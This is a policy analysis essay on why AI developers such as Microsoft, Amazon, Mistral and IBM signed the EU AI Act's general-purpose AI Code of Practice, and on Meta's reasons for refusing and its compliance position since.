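The White House had no system for monitoring the promises and no penalty for breaking them. The AI Office can demand evidence, which may matter more than the promise. When Wan and colleagues asked companies about model theft for their 2025 Index, some disclosed their protections for the first time, and eight of the 13 developers earned the point. The two studies covered different companies, so their scores are not directly comparable, but asking directly produced information that a public commitment had not.

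Meta scored 67% on the White House commitments, level with Amazon and above IBM (53%) and Cohere (43%). The other three later signed the Code, so a customer using these scores to predict which company would refuse would not have picked Meta.

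## Why Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and others signed

Few signatories have explained their decision in public. Microsoft gave its reasons in a single sentence on LinkedIn, while Amazon, Mistral and IBM appear to have given none. For those three, an explanation has to start from the models each company makes, who buys them and how much of the Code it already followed. This evidence can show that signing suited a company, but not that this was why it signed.

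### Microsoft

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents. He said Microsoft wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, as Foo (2025) reported in *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*.

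Microsoft announced its decision on 31 July. Nanna-Louise Linde, its vice-president for European government affairs, gave three reasons in a post quoted by CIO Dive (2025): to build trust in Microsoft's models, to support the European AI ecosystem, and to show that the company complies with EU law. She added that the AI Act was complex and would benefit from simplification. The Commission also cites trust and proof of compliance as benefits of signing. Linde did not explain how signing would support the ecosystem.

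In July 2025, Microsoft's own models were mostly small, such as the open-weight Phi family, which customers can run on modest hardware. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and Microsoft trained it on 9.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 8 × 10^23 operations. That is about eight times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, but a twelfth of the threshold for systemic risk. If Phi-4 had been its only concern, Microsoft could have signed the code without the Safety and Security chapter.

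In late August 2025, four weeks after signing, Microsoft began public tests of a larger model, MAI-1-preview, which it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations in roughly three weeks. Microsoft did not say how long the training took, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model crossed the threshold. But the company probably had the model in mind when it read the Code in July.

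Most of the models that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud service come from other developers. OpenAI is the provider of its own models under the Act even when a customer buys them from Microsoft, and it signed the Code itself. Microsoft's signature does not cover Meta's Llama models, which Azure also offers. Microsoft also builds OpenAI's models into products such as Copilot, so it is one of the downstream companies that the Code's documentation measures are meant to help. It would get that help even if it had not signed, but it would be awkward for Microsoft to ask its suppliers to follow a code that it had refused to sign.

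Refusing could also have damaged Microsoft's standing with European customers. In April 2025, when many of them were worried about depending on American cloud companies, Smith published a set of promises to Europe, including one to go to court if any government ordered Microsoft to suspend its cloud services there. A public quarrel with the Commission three months later would have undercut that message. This is an inference, though it fits Linde's emphasis on trust and compliance with EU law.

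Microsoft had already done some of the work that the Safety and Security chapter requires, so it did not have to build a system from scratch. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Microsoft published its framework in February 2025, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models. The Code also requires signatories to assess large-scale manipulation, bring in independent evaluators and meet fixed deadlines, which adds to Microsoft's costs.

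These circumstances support Linde's stated reasons, with one reservation about trust. Microsoft declined to take part in the Transparency Index, which it could have joined if it had wanted above all to reassure people about its models. Signing the Code was a way to gain trust with little public disclosure.

### Amazon

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that Amazon was among the first 26 signatories. The company has not publicly explained why it signed, so all the motives in this part are inferred.

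Amazon launched its Nova models in December 2024 and sells them to businesses through Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Cohere. Amazon's signature therefore covers only some of the models sold on Bedrock. It doesn't cover Llama, for example, because Meta is the provider of that model.

The best evidence about Amazon's costs comes from July 2025, the month it signed, when it published a safety evaluation of Nova Premier, then its most capable model. Amazon's researchers tested whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They used automated tests, expert attempts to provoke dangerous answers, and studies of how much the model improved people's performance. They compared the results with limits Amazon had set in its safety framework in February and concluded that the model was safe to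 release.

That sequence resembles the one in the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Amazon's framework, like Microsoft's, left out manipulation, so Amazon would have had to add at least that subject. But it already employed people who did such evaluations and had accepted that a bad result could delay a launch. The burden of being held to the Code's commitments (H) is fairly small for a company in that position.

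Having a framework can't be the whole explanation, because Meta had published one too. Competition between cloud companies may also have mattered. Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, becoming the first big American cloud provider to do so publicly, according to CIO Dive. Microsoft followed the next day. If Amazon had refused, it would have been the only one of the three missing from the list on 1 August, and the other two could have pointed this out to European customers. But nobody outside Amazon knows when it decided to sign, and it could have decided before either rival's announcement.

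Amazon also faces the highest maximum fine of any mid-tier developer, so reducing the chance of a fine is worth more to it than to the others. Lower compliance risk at little extra cost is probably the best explanation for its signature, and customers' expectations the next best.

### Mistral and the letter asking for a delay

Mistral's decision looks inconsistent at first. On 3 July 2025, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined dozens of European business leaders in asking the Commission to postpone the AI Act by two years (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). By 18 July, Mistral had said it would sign the Code, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice for general-purpose AI* (2025). Foo wrote that day that Mistral had already signed, but MLex's version seems likelier because the AI Office had issued its invitation only the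 day before.

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the American investment firm General Catalyst, published the letter. General Catalyst invests in Mistral. Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counted 46 signatories at the start, and the copy on the group's website has 58 names. Most of the letter's signatories, including Airbus, Carrefour and Mercedes-Benz, mainly use AI that others have developed, so they never had to decide whether to sign the Code. Only Mistral and Black Forest Labs appear on both the letter and the Commission's list of Code signatories.

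The business leaders asked for a "clock-stop", a pause before the main duties took effect. It would cover general-purpose models, whose rules were due in August 2025, and high-risk AI systems, whose rules were due a year later. They described EU rules as "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex", and pointed out that the duties for general-purpose models were about to apply although the Commission had not yet released the Code. They did not ask the EU to repeal the Act, and they could not have objected to the final text of the Code, which came out a week later.

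The letter asked the EU to postpone the date the law applied, which only the EU could do. By signing the code, Mistral chose how to show compliance once that date arrived. It could ask for more time and still prepare for the EU to refuse.

The Commission quickly refused the delay. In early July, Heise reported that Virkkunen would consider a postponement only if the Code was not ready in time. Its publication on 10 July removed that possibility. ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reports that the appeal did not change the timetable, and The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* also reports that the Commission declined. From 2 August, any new model that Mistral released had to comply with Article 53. Mistral may have preferred a delay to signing, and signing to complying without the Code, which would explain why it asked for a delay and then signed.

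The Code also addressed part of the complaint. In a policy paper written after it signed, Mistral AI proposes that new EU rules should not apply until the necessary standards and guidelines are available. By that principle, Mistral was in a better position in late July than at the start of the month, because it now had the Code and the Commission's guidelines, though not the harmonised standards. In the same paper, it still asks the EU to clarify what documentation the Act requires, speed up the standards and define the thresholds for systemic risk.

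Signing did not stop Mistral's allies from getting some of what they wanted. The EU later postponed the high-risk duties, though not those for general-purpose models. Lufthansa, whose head of technology had signed the letter, likewise asked for a delay in 2025 and had signed the EU's code on labelling AI content by November 2026.

#### What Mistral gained

Mistral has not said publicly what it hoped to gain by signing. In its policy paper, it writes that it has experienced "legal uncertainty that complicates contracts and customer relationships". The remark is about building a start-up in Europe in general, but the Code can reduce this kind of uncertainty. When a bank asks whether a Mistral model complies with the AI Act, a salesperson can say that Mistral follows the Code, which the Commission has approved. Without the Code, Mistral's lawyers would have to explain the company's own approach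 to each customer.

The explanation that signing required little extra work fits Amazon well but Mistral poorly. Mistral had also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but it does not appear to have done so by July 2025. It disclosed little about how it obtained its training data and scored no points on this in the Transparency Index. If one of its models counted as posing systemic risk, Mistral had more new work to do than Microsoft or Amazon, with fewer staff.

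Public-sector customers are another plausible reason, because European governments want alternatives to American suppliers and Mistral is the best-known candidate:

- In June 2025, shortly before the Code came out, Luxembourg agreed a partnership covering public services, with a separate contract for its armed forces, as the Luxembourg government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025) describes.
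- In November 2025, France and Germany announced that they intended to work with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration. The planned uses in BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a statement from the German digital ministry, include sorting invoices and checking accounts.
- In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry gave Mistral a framework agreement that is also open to bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

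These agreements are weak evidence that signing the Code wins contracts. Luxembourg chose Mistral before there was a Code to sign. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a defence ministry has less reason than most buyers to care about it. A simpler explanation for all three agreements is that the governments wanted a European supplier.

Mistral's own proposals also support this. It wants the EU to give European companies a preference in public contracts for strategic technologies. To qualify, a company would need to have its seat and substantial operations in the EU and be controlled by European owners. Complying with the Code is not one of the criteria. Mistral also wants EU institutions to use European AI by default and to spend at least €20 million a year on it.

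Signing matters more to Mistral as a way to avoid embarrassment. Mistral asks Brussels for procurement preferences, research money and faster visas, so it has good reason not to reject a code the Commission is promoting. A government would also struggle to present Mistral as the European alternative if OpenAI and Google had accepted the EU's code and Mistral had not. Home-market politics and the need to give customers a clear answer are together the most convincing explanation, but no statement from Mistral confirms it.

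### Smaller developers and the business market

IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow and WRITER sell mainly to businesses and public bodies, while Black Forest Labs makes image generators. Many of their models are too small for the systemic-risk duties, so these companies may have committed to only eight of the Code's 40 measures. The table uses the same estimate as for Phi-4 to show how far some of these models are from the threshold, and includes Mistral for comparison.

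| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 3.0 8B | 8 billion | 12 trillion | About 6 × 10^23, or 6% of the systemic-risk threshold |
| Cohere Command A | 111 billion | Not published | Reaches 10^25 at about 15 trillion tokens |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | Not published | Reaches 10^25 at about 14 trillion tokens |

IBM's model is far below the compute threshold for systemic risk. Cohere's and Mistral's models may be close to it if they were trained on about as much data as Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which used about 15 trillion tokens. For those two companies, signing the Safety and Security chapter could be a real commitment now or become one soon.

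**IBM** seems to have made no public statement on its reasons. It releases its Granite models under an open-source licence, so it may be exempt from most of the documentation duties and have little need for the Transparency chapter. It more likely signed to reassure customers. IBM advertises that Granite is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and recommends the models for finance, healthcare and the public sector. ISO 42001 is not one of the EU's harmonised standards and gives no presumption of conformity. A company that pays for such a certificate evidently thinks its customers value outside approval, and signing the Code is an easy addition. IBM's top score on the Transparency Index suggests it also had very little to change.

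**Cohere, ServiceNow and WRITER** have similar customers, who often have compliance departments and ask suppliers for documents. Cohere lets businesses run its models on their own computers, and ServiceNow builds models into software for office tasks. Judging by their businesses, all three probably already answered questions like those on the Code's documentation form, so signing would have formalised a service they had to offer anyway.

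**Aleph Alpha**, a German company that works with public authorities and manufacturers, is similar to Mistral but smaller. It presents itself as a supplier that European institutions can trust with sensitive data, and refusing to sign would have weakened that claim.

**Black Forest Labs** is a different case because it is most exposed on copyright. Artists and photo agencies have sued several makers of image generators. Signing gives the company an approved outline for the copyright policy that Article 53 requires, though it does not protect it from lawsuits. Its co-founder Robin Rombach signed the letter asking for a delay, and the company joined the Code later than most signatories. As a small firm, it may have wanted to see how the Code worked first, or it may have had other priorities.

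Among the small signatories, AMD Silo AI did explain its decision. The Finnish laboratory, which the American chipmaker AMD bought in 2024, announced its signature on 20 August 2025. AMD (2025) argues that transparent and predictable rules help to develop AI in Europe, and describes the signature as part of its commitment to obey the law in each of its markets. It also mentions the laboratory's work on EU-supported projects such as OpenEuroLLM, which is building open language models for European languages. A developer that takes part in EU projects has an interest in good relations with the Commission, though AMD does not claim that any project required a signature. The laboratory is not on the Commission's lists of April or September 2026. It may have withdrawn or never agreed to be listed.

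### xAI's partial signature

xAI shows that a developer could accept the part of the Code it liked and leave the rest. It signed the Safety and Security chapter because it "supports AI safety", but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, as The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports. In numbers, it accepted 32 measures and turned down eight. What it forfeits is the use of the Code for its duties under Article 53. On transparency and copyright, the European Commission expects it to prove its compliance by other means, just like a company that signed nothing. It keeps the benefits of signing for systemic risk, where the legal duties are vaguest.

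### Did the signatories agree with the Code?

The signatories' own statements suggest that some had reservations about the Code, so the split between them and Meta was not simply one between supporters and critics. TechInformed described most of the large AI companies as having signed "despite their misgivings".

Google is the clearest example of a company that had concerns about the Code but still signed all three chapters. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the Code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. He named three dangers: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Each corresponds to something in the Code. The Copyright chapter adds detail to existing law, the Safety and Security chapter requires an assessment before release,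 and the AI Office receives unredacted reports.

Google could have signed every chapter except Copyright, an option the Commission had confirmed by 18 July, according to MLex. It signed the whole Code instead, which suggests it thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks of the parts it disliked.

Other companies criticized the AI Act rather than the Code. Linde called for simplifying the Act, which binds Microsoft whether or not it signs the Code. Mistral and Black Forest Labs had objected to the Act's timetable. A company can hold either view and still think the Code is the easiest way to comply with the Act.

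Agreement with the Code partly explains why companies signed, because the final text was easier for industry to accept than the drafts. Google wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, as saying that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and therefore had "no excuse not to uphold the Code". If the experts had kept the stricter wording, some of the signatories might have refused.

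Public criticism also doesn't reliably show what companies think. Google and Microsoft knew that the Commission would review the Code within two years and was preparing to simplify its digital laws. They had a reason to criticize even measures they could accept, since praise would have weakened their case for changes. Walker wrote that Google signed in the hope that the Code, "as applied", would give Europeans access to good AI tools. Signing benefits a company that cares about how the AI Office applies the Code, because signatories can take part in the Taskforce's discussions.

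The companies that signed seem to have tolerated the Code rather than agreed with it. Companies with strong objections to parts of it signed when they still had enough to gain, and xAI, which objected most strongly, still signed one chapter.

### Stated and inferred reasons

In the table, "stated" means the company gave the reason or something very close to it. "Inferred" means the reason fits the company's circumstances. A dash means the evidence for the reason is weak or absent. xAI is not included because its only stated reason was support for AI safety.

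| Developer | Proof of compliance | Customers' trust | Relations with the EU and its governments | Little extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Stated | Stated | Stated | Inferred |
| Amazon | Inferred | Inferred | – | Inferred |
| Mistral | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | – |
| IBM | – | Inferred | – | Inferred |
| Cohere | Inferred | Inferred | – | – |
| ServiceNow, WRITER | Inferred | Inferred | – | Inferred |
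| Aleph Alpha | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | – |
| Black Forest Labs | Inferred | – | – | – |
| AMD Silo AI | Stated | – | Stated | – |

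## Why Meta refused

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025 in a LinkedIn post by Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer. Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes the three claims he made:

- The Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers".
- It contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".
- This "over-reach" will "throttle" work on the most advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on them.

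Kaplan did not say which chapters or measures he meant, and Meta does not appear to have published a fuller explanation since, so anyone testing the claims has to look for the passages he might have had in mind.

### Does the Code create legal uncertainty?

Parts of the Copyright chapter are open-ended. A signatory must obey robots.txt, and also other machine-readable opt-outs once rightsholders have widely adopted them and the industry has generally agreed on them in discussions that the EU will facilitate. A company that signed in July 2025 could not know which opt-outs would qualify. According to the full text on the Future of Life Institute's site, a signatory must also check that its copyright policy complies with each member state's version of copyright law before it copies anything there. Signing the Code does not protect a company that gets this wrong.

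Law firms also found problems in other parts of the code. The American firm Paul Weiss noted that the final text gave less detail than the drafts on what a safety framework must contain, which left "a lack of clarity". Freshfields warned that a single copyright policy covering every model could be awkward for a company that manages many versions.

Kaplan's first claim is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it is a weak reason for not signing, because most of this uncertainty comes from the law and applies to Meta whether or not it signs. Article 53 requires every provider to respect opt-outs, and a provider that doesn't sign has to work out for itself which signals count.

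Signing could also create new legal uncertainty. The Code leaves rightsholders' existing legal remedies untouched, so a publisher suing a signatory could cite a broken commitment as evidence that the company knew what it should have done. A judge might give that evidence little weight, but Meta was already defending copyright cases and had more reason than most companies to avoid the risk.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

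The table compares the measures most likely to support Kaplan's second claim with the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What the Code asks of a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | Identify and respect them with state-of-the-art technologies | Obey robots.txt and other widely adopted signals |
| Pirate sites | A policy to comply with EU copyright law | Keep crawlers away from sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers |
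| Copying in a model's output | No specific duty | Technical safeguards against infringing output |
| Complaints from rightsholders | No specific duty | A contact point and a complaints procedure |
| Testing for systemic risk | Evaluation with standardised protocols, including adversarial testing | The same, with independent outside evaluators in most cases |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | First report within 2 to 15 days |

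Some of these measures, such as the deadlines for incident reports and the rule on robots.txt, only make a vague duty specific, which is the purpose of a code. The rule on pirate sites is close to existing law, because the EU's exception for text and data mining applies only to works that a company can lawfully access.

Kaplan has a better case on output. The measure covers what downstream systems generate, even if another company runs the system. Still, a policy for complying with copyright law could reasonably cover output, because a model that reproduces a protected novel may infringe copyright. The complaints procedure and the outside evaluators are even harder to find in the wording of the Act.

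The European Commission replies that the Code "does not impose obligations" and helps companies meet the duties they already have, without extending them or adding burdens. The Commission is right about obligations, since Meta does not have to run a complaints procedure and the Commission could not fine it merely for lacking one. Kaplan, however, wrote about "measures", and a company can object to a measure even if it is free to decline it. The Commission's assurance about burdens is less convincing, because a signatory must pay for a complaints procedure that the Act does not mention.

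The Commission also weakened its reply in November 2026, when Virkkunen said the Act itself requires external testing. If the AI Office adopts that reading, Kaplan will have been right to suspect that voluntary measures could become mandatory, but refusing to sign will not have spared Meta from the testing.

### Has the Code held back AI in Europe?

Signatories continued to release their main models in the EU. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-5, released five days after the duties began to apply; Google's Gemini 3, released in November; and Mistral's 3-series, released in the week before the article appeared in December. These releases are evidence against a "throttle", but not against milder effects, such as a launch delayed by three weeks or a dropped feature, which nobody outside the company can see.

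Meta's delays in Europe began before the Code existed. In 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission asked Meta to postpone training its models on adult users' posts, and the company put its European plans for its AI assistant on hold. A month later, it said it would not release its multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. According to Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week*, the assistant eventually reached 41 European countries, at first mainly for text queries. These delays are evidence for a complaint about European regulation in general, and especially about data protection, but not for one about the Code, which developers had not yet been asked to sign.

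Kaplan supported his claim about European companies by citing the business leaders' letter asking for a delay, but that letter was about the Act and predated the final Code. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* counts Google and Meta among the companies that wanted the delay, but Google did not sign the letter, and Kaplan wrote of sharing "concerns raised by these businesses".

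### The same objection from companies that signed

Kaplan's objections were not unique to Meta. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, criticised the Code within a day of its publication. Stieffatre's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reports that the association called the burden on developers "disproportionate" and said the copyright section "has worsened" and included new measures outside the Act's remit. Boniface de Champris, a policy manager at the association, said signatories would be at a disadvantage to non-signatories unless the text improved.

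Amazon and Google signed the Code three weeks later, although its text had not changed. A trade association does not speak for each member on every point, but Google made similar criticisms under its own name. Dislike of the Code therefore cannot by itself explain Meta's refusal.

Some of the industry disagreed with CCIA. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed better protection for trade secrets and "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act". Its point about scope is nearly the opposite of Kaplan's second claim.

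The motives considered next are inferences from Meta's circumstances. The company has confirmed none of them.

### Copyright lawsuits

When Meta refused, it was defending lawsuits over the books it had used to train Llama. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, American authors including Sarah Silverman accused the company of downloading their work from LibGen, an online library of pirated books. On 25 June 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence before him. He stressed that the authors had argued their case poorly and that he was not declaring such training lawful in general. The case continued over a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated files while downloading them. In March, three French associations of publishers and authors had also sued Meta in Paris, where American fair use is no defence.

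The Copyright chapter touches on the same subject. Signatories promise that their crawlers will avoid recognised pirate sites, and Meta's opponents would have quoted that promise. The promise concerns future crawling, so it would not have been an admission, and it may not cover the direct download of a collection of files. Still, Meta had reason to be careful about what it signed during such a case.

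Copyright litigation might explain why Meta refused the Code's Copyright chapter, but not why it refused all three chapters. Meta could have left out the Copyright chapter, as xAI did, and signed the other two. Other companies facing copyright suits also signed the Code. Anthropic accepted all of it while defending a class action over books it had taken from pirate libraries, which it agreed within weeks to settle for $1.5 billion. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google also signed while defending copyright cases.

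### Open-weight models and the exemption

Meta was the best-known American developer of open-weight models, and it described Llama as open source. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from documenting them for the AI Office and for downstream companies, and from appointing a representative in the EU. On the day Kaplan announced the refusal, the European Commission published guidelines with a strict definition of open source, and Llama did not fit it:

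- Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The guidelines give a limit on the number of users as an example of a restriction that disqualifies a licence.
- Meta's terms for Llama 4 deny the right to use the models to people living in the EU and companies based there. The guidelines allow some checks on who obtains a model, but not unfair discrimination, for example by country of origin.
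- The exemption never covers a model with systemic risk. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold.

The Code is also a poor fit for some open-weight developers. Its Safety and Security chapter requires monitoring after release, which is harder when other people run copies of the model on their own computers. These developers could fairly complain that the drafters were thinking mainly of models that companies run on their own servers.

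The open-source exemption comes from the Act, so Meta could not widen it by refusing the Code. Mistral, IBM, Google and Microsoft also release open-weight models, and all four signed. An open-source licence would not have removed the copyright duties either, because the Commission reasons that publishing a model's parameters reveals little about its training data.

Meta has since moved away from openly releasing its best models. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, without publishing its parameters. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said in October that the company generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. If open release was a motive for refusing the Code in 2025, it is a weaker one now.

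### An advertising business

Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising. In July 2025, it gave its models away or used them in its own apps, so few European customers were asking it for proof of compliance. Even in April 2026, few people could use Muse Spark outside Meta's products, as Fortune (2026) reported. A bank might choose Mistral or Cohere because the company signed the Code, but an advertiser on Instagram has no such reason to care whether Meta signed.

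This difference separates Meta from most signatories better than either copyright or open release does. It explains why Meta had little to gain from signing, though not why it objected so loudly. It also fits 2025 better than 2026, because Meta now has the kind of customers who might ask whether it follows the Code. *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta introduced a paid tier for developers using its models in July 2026. Muse Spark Open, a version with downloadable parameters, is available through Google's and Amazon's cloud services and from Nebius, a Dutch company.

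Meta may also have had a practical reason to wait. In April 2026, it said it had spent the past nine months rebuilding the technology behind its models (Shrivastava, 2026, *'Muse Spark' will power Meta AI assistant on app and web*), so the work began around July 2025, the month Meta refused to sign. If Meta did not yet know how it would build and release its next models, it had reason not to promise how it would assess them. The timing is the only evidence for this explanation.

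### Disputes with Brussels and support from Washington

Meta was already in open conflict with the EU. In the summer of 2024, Mark Zuckerberg and Spotify's chief executive, Daniel Ek, jointly criticised Europe's "risk-averse, complex regulation", according to ITPro. Later that year, Meta was not among the first signatories of the AI Pact, an earlier set of voluntary pledges that the Commission had promoted. In April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising.

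The way Meta refused suggests a political purpose. If it had disliked only certain measures, it could have signed a single chapter or, like Alibaba, stayed off the list without comment. Instead, Kaplan opened the announcement with "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", which criticises European policy as a whole.

Meta did not refuse every Commission code, though, and was evidently willing to sign one it had reservations about when the subject suited it. In 2026 it agreed to sign the separate code on labelling AI content, but Reinisch, its vice-president for public policy in Europe, warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers. He promised to work with the AI Office to keep the approach practical.

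Meta could also expect sympathy from the US government. President Trump had called for a pause to the AI Act, and the US mission to the EU had objected to the draft Code in spring 2025. On 1 August, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the administration was accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The US government's support probably made refusing less risky for Meta, but it cannot explain the decision, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI worked under the same government and all signed.

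### What the refusal did not avoid

Refusing to sign did not change Meta's duties under the Act. The deadline for meeting them depends on when each model reached the EU market.

| Model | Reached the market | Deadline | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 2 August 2027 | Presumed, at about 3.6 × 10^25 operations |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | 2 August 2027, if Meta offered them in the EU | Probably none, at about 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 |
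| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | On release | Likely, but not publicly confirmed |
| Muse Image | 7 July 2026 | On release | Not publicly known |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | On release | Depends on how Meta made it |

The Llama 4 estimates are based on the 17 billion parameters each model uses at a time. For the older models, Meta still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content by August 2027, though it may not have to retrain them.

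Muse Spark had no such grace period. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model gives the date it reached the EU market as "4/8/26". This must mean 8 April, not 4 August, because the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had assessed the document by 21 July.

The summary also suggests that Muse Spark may have crossed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, of images and video, and of audio. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would pass the threshold with about 56 billion parameters. Meta has not published Muse Spark's size, and this estimate is only approximate for a model of its kind, but a leading model could easily be that large. If Muse Spark crossed the threshold, Meta had to notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission.

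Whether Muse Glimmer qualifies for the open-source exemption may depend on how Meta trained it. The model has 30 billion parameters, and Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a licence with none of Llama's restrictions. TechCentral.ie describes it as derived from Muse Spark. If Meta trained Glimmer to imitate the larger model's output, a technique called distillation, the guidelines let Meta leave out the computing power used to train Muse Spark. If Meta started from Muse Spark's own parameters, it must include that computing power, which could make Glimmer a systemic-risk model. Meta would then lose the exemption despite the licence.

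Meta faces the same choice with its larger models. The Next Web's report on Muse Spark 1.3, *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the decision whether to publish the parameters was also a decision about compliance.

### What Meta has published

Meta does not appear to have published a gap analysis or any other full account of how it complies without the Code. The nearest thing is its summary of Muse Spark's training content, which uses a European Commission template that is mandatory for every provider. Meta answered "No" to the template's question about whether it has signed the Code.

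The next part of the form covers how the company respects copyright opt-outs. Meta wrote that its policy is to provide information about its crawlers on its website for developers, and gave a link. Elsewhere in the form, it wrote that its crawlers "are designed to respect standard web protocols", which probably include robots.txt, though Meta does not name it. In the field for the most relevant domains that the crawlers visited, Meta listed none and gave the same link. It also disclosed that it trained the model on Facebook and Instagram data and on people's conversations with its AI.

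AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the summary 54% for transparency (a C) and 49% for usefulness (a D+). The answers on crawled data scored only 24% for usefulness. These poor grades are typical of the 39 summaries the group had found from all providers by 7 August 2026. Most grades were C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, according to the group's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It also counted another 20 models that it thought should have had a summary but did not.

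Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image is dated 6 July, one day before the model reached the EU. The surviving summary for Muse Spark is a second version dated 8 July, three months after that model's release, and the AI Accountability Lab could not find the first. Meta may therefore have been late with Muse Spark, but signatories had been late too. In early 2026, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) found that no major provider had yet published a summary for its new models.

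Meta has disclosed much more about safety. It published a report of about 150 pages on the tests it ran before releasing Muse Spark and the evidence behind its decision to launch. The subjects include cyberattacks and loss of human control, two of the four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must examine. Meta made more public than the Code requires of signatories. It wrote the report to justify a launch and did not organise it around Article 55, so the AI Office would probably still have questions. But the report would be a sensible starting point for showing compliance by other means.

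The report is also a change from Llama 4, for which Meta published no technical report. Of the six companies that the Transparency Index has scored every year, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Most of that decline came before Meta had to decide whether to sign the Code, so the refusal did not cause it.

### What Meta has kept out of the EU

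Muse is also the name of an AI agent that runs on Muse Spark and can shop, book travel and send emails for its users. *Muse de Meta passe à la vitesse supérieure* (Ogouchi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agent was available only in the United States and Canada, and Europeans had to wait. The agent reached the United Kingdom in November.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code is unlikely to be why it has withheld the agent from the EU. The Code covers models, and by Meta's own account Muse Spark, the model behind the agent, has been on the EU market since April. Withholding the agent therefore does not remove Meta's duties on the model. Data protection and consumer law are more likely obstacles, because the agent reads people's email and spends their money, but Meta's actual reason is unclear.

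The UK launch of Meta's Muse AI agent shows that the company will make voluntary commitments to a regulator when it wants to sell a product. Meta spoke to the data protection and competition authorities before the launch and agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*.

### Was refusing a mistake?

The best argument for Meta's decision is its timing. In July 2025, its existing models had two years to comply, and the Commission could not fine anyone for a year. Llama 4 had just disappointed, and its successor was nine months away. Few customers would have rewarded Meta for signing. By waiting, Meta avoided making promises about copyright during a lawsuit, and it gave up little because it could sign later. Meta was also telling governments that European rules were excessive, so accepting more than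 the law required would have looked inconsistent.

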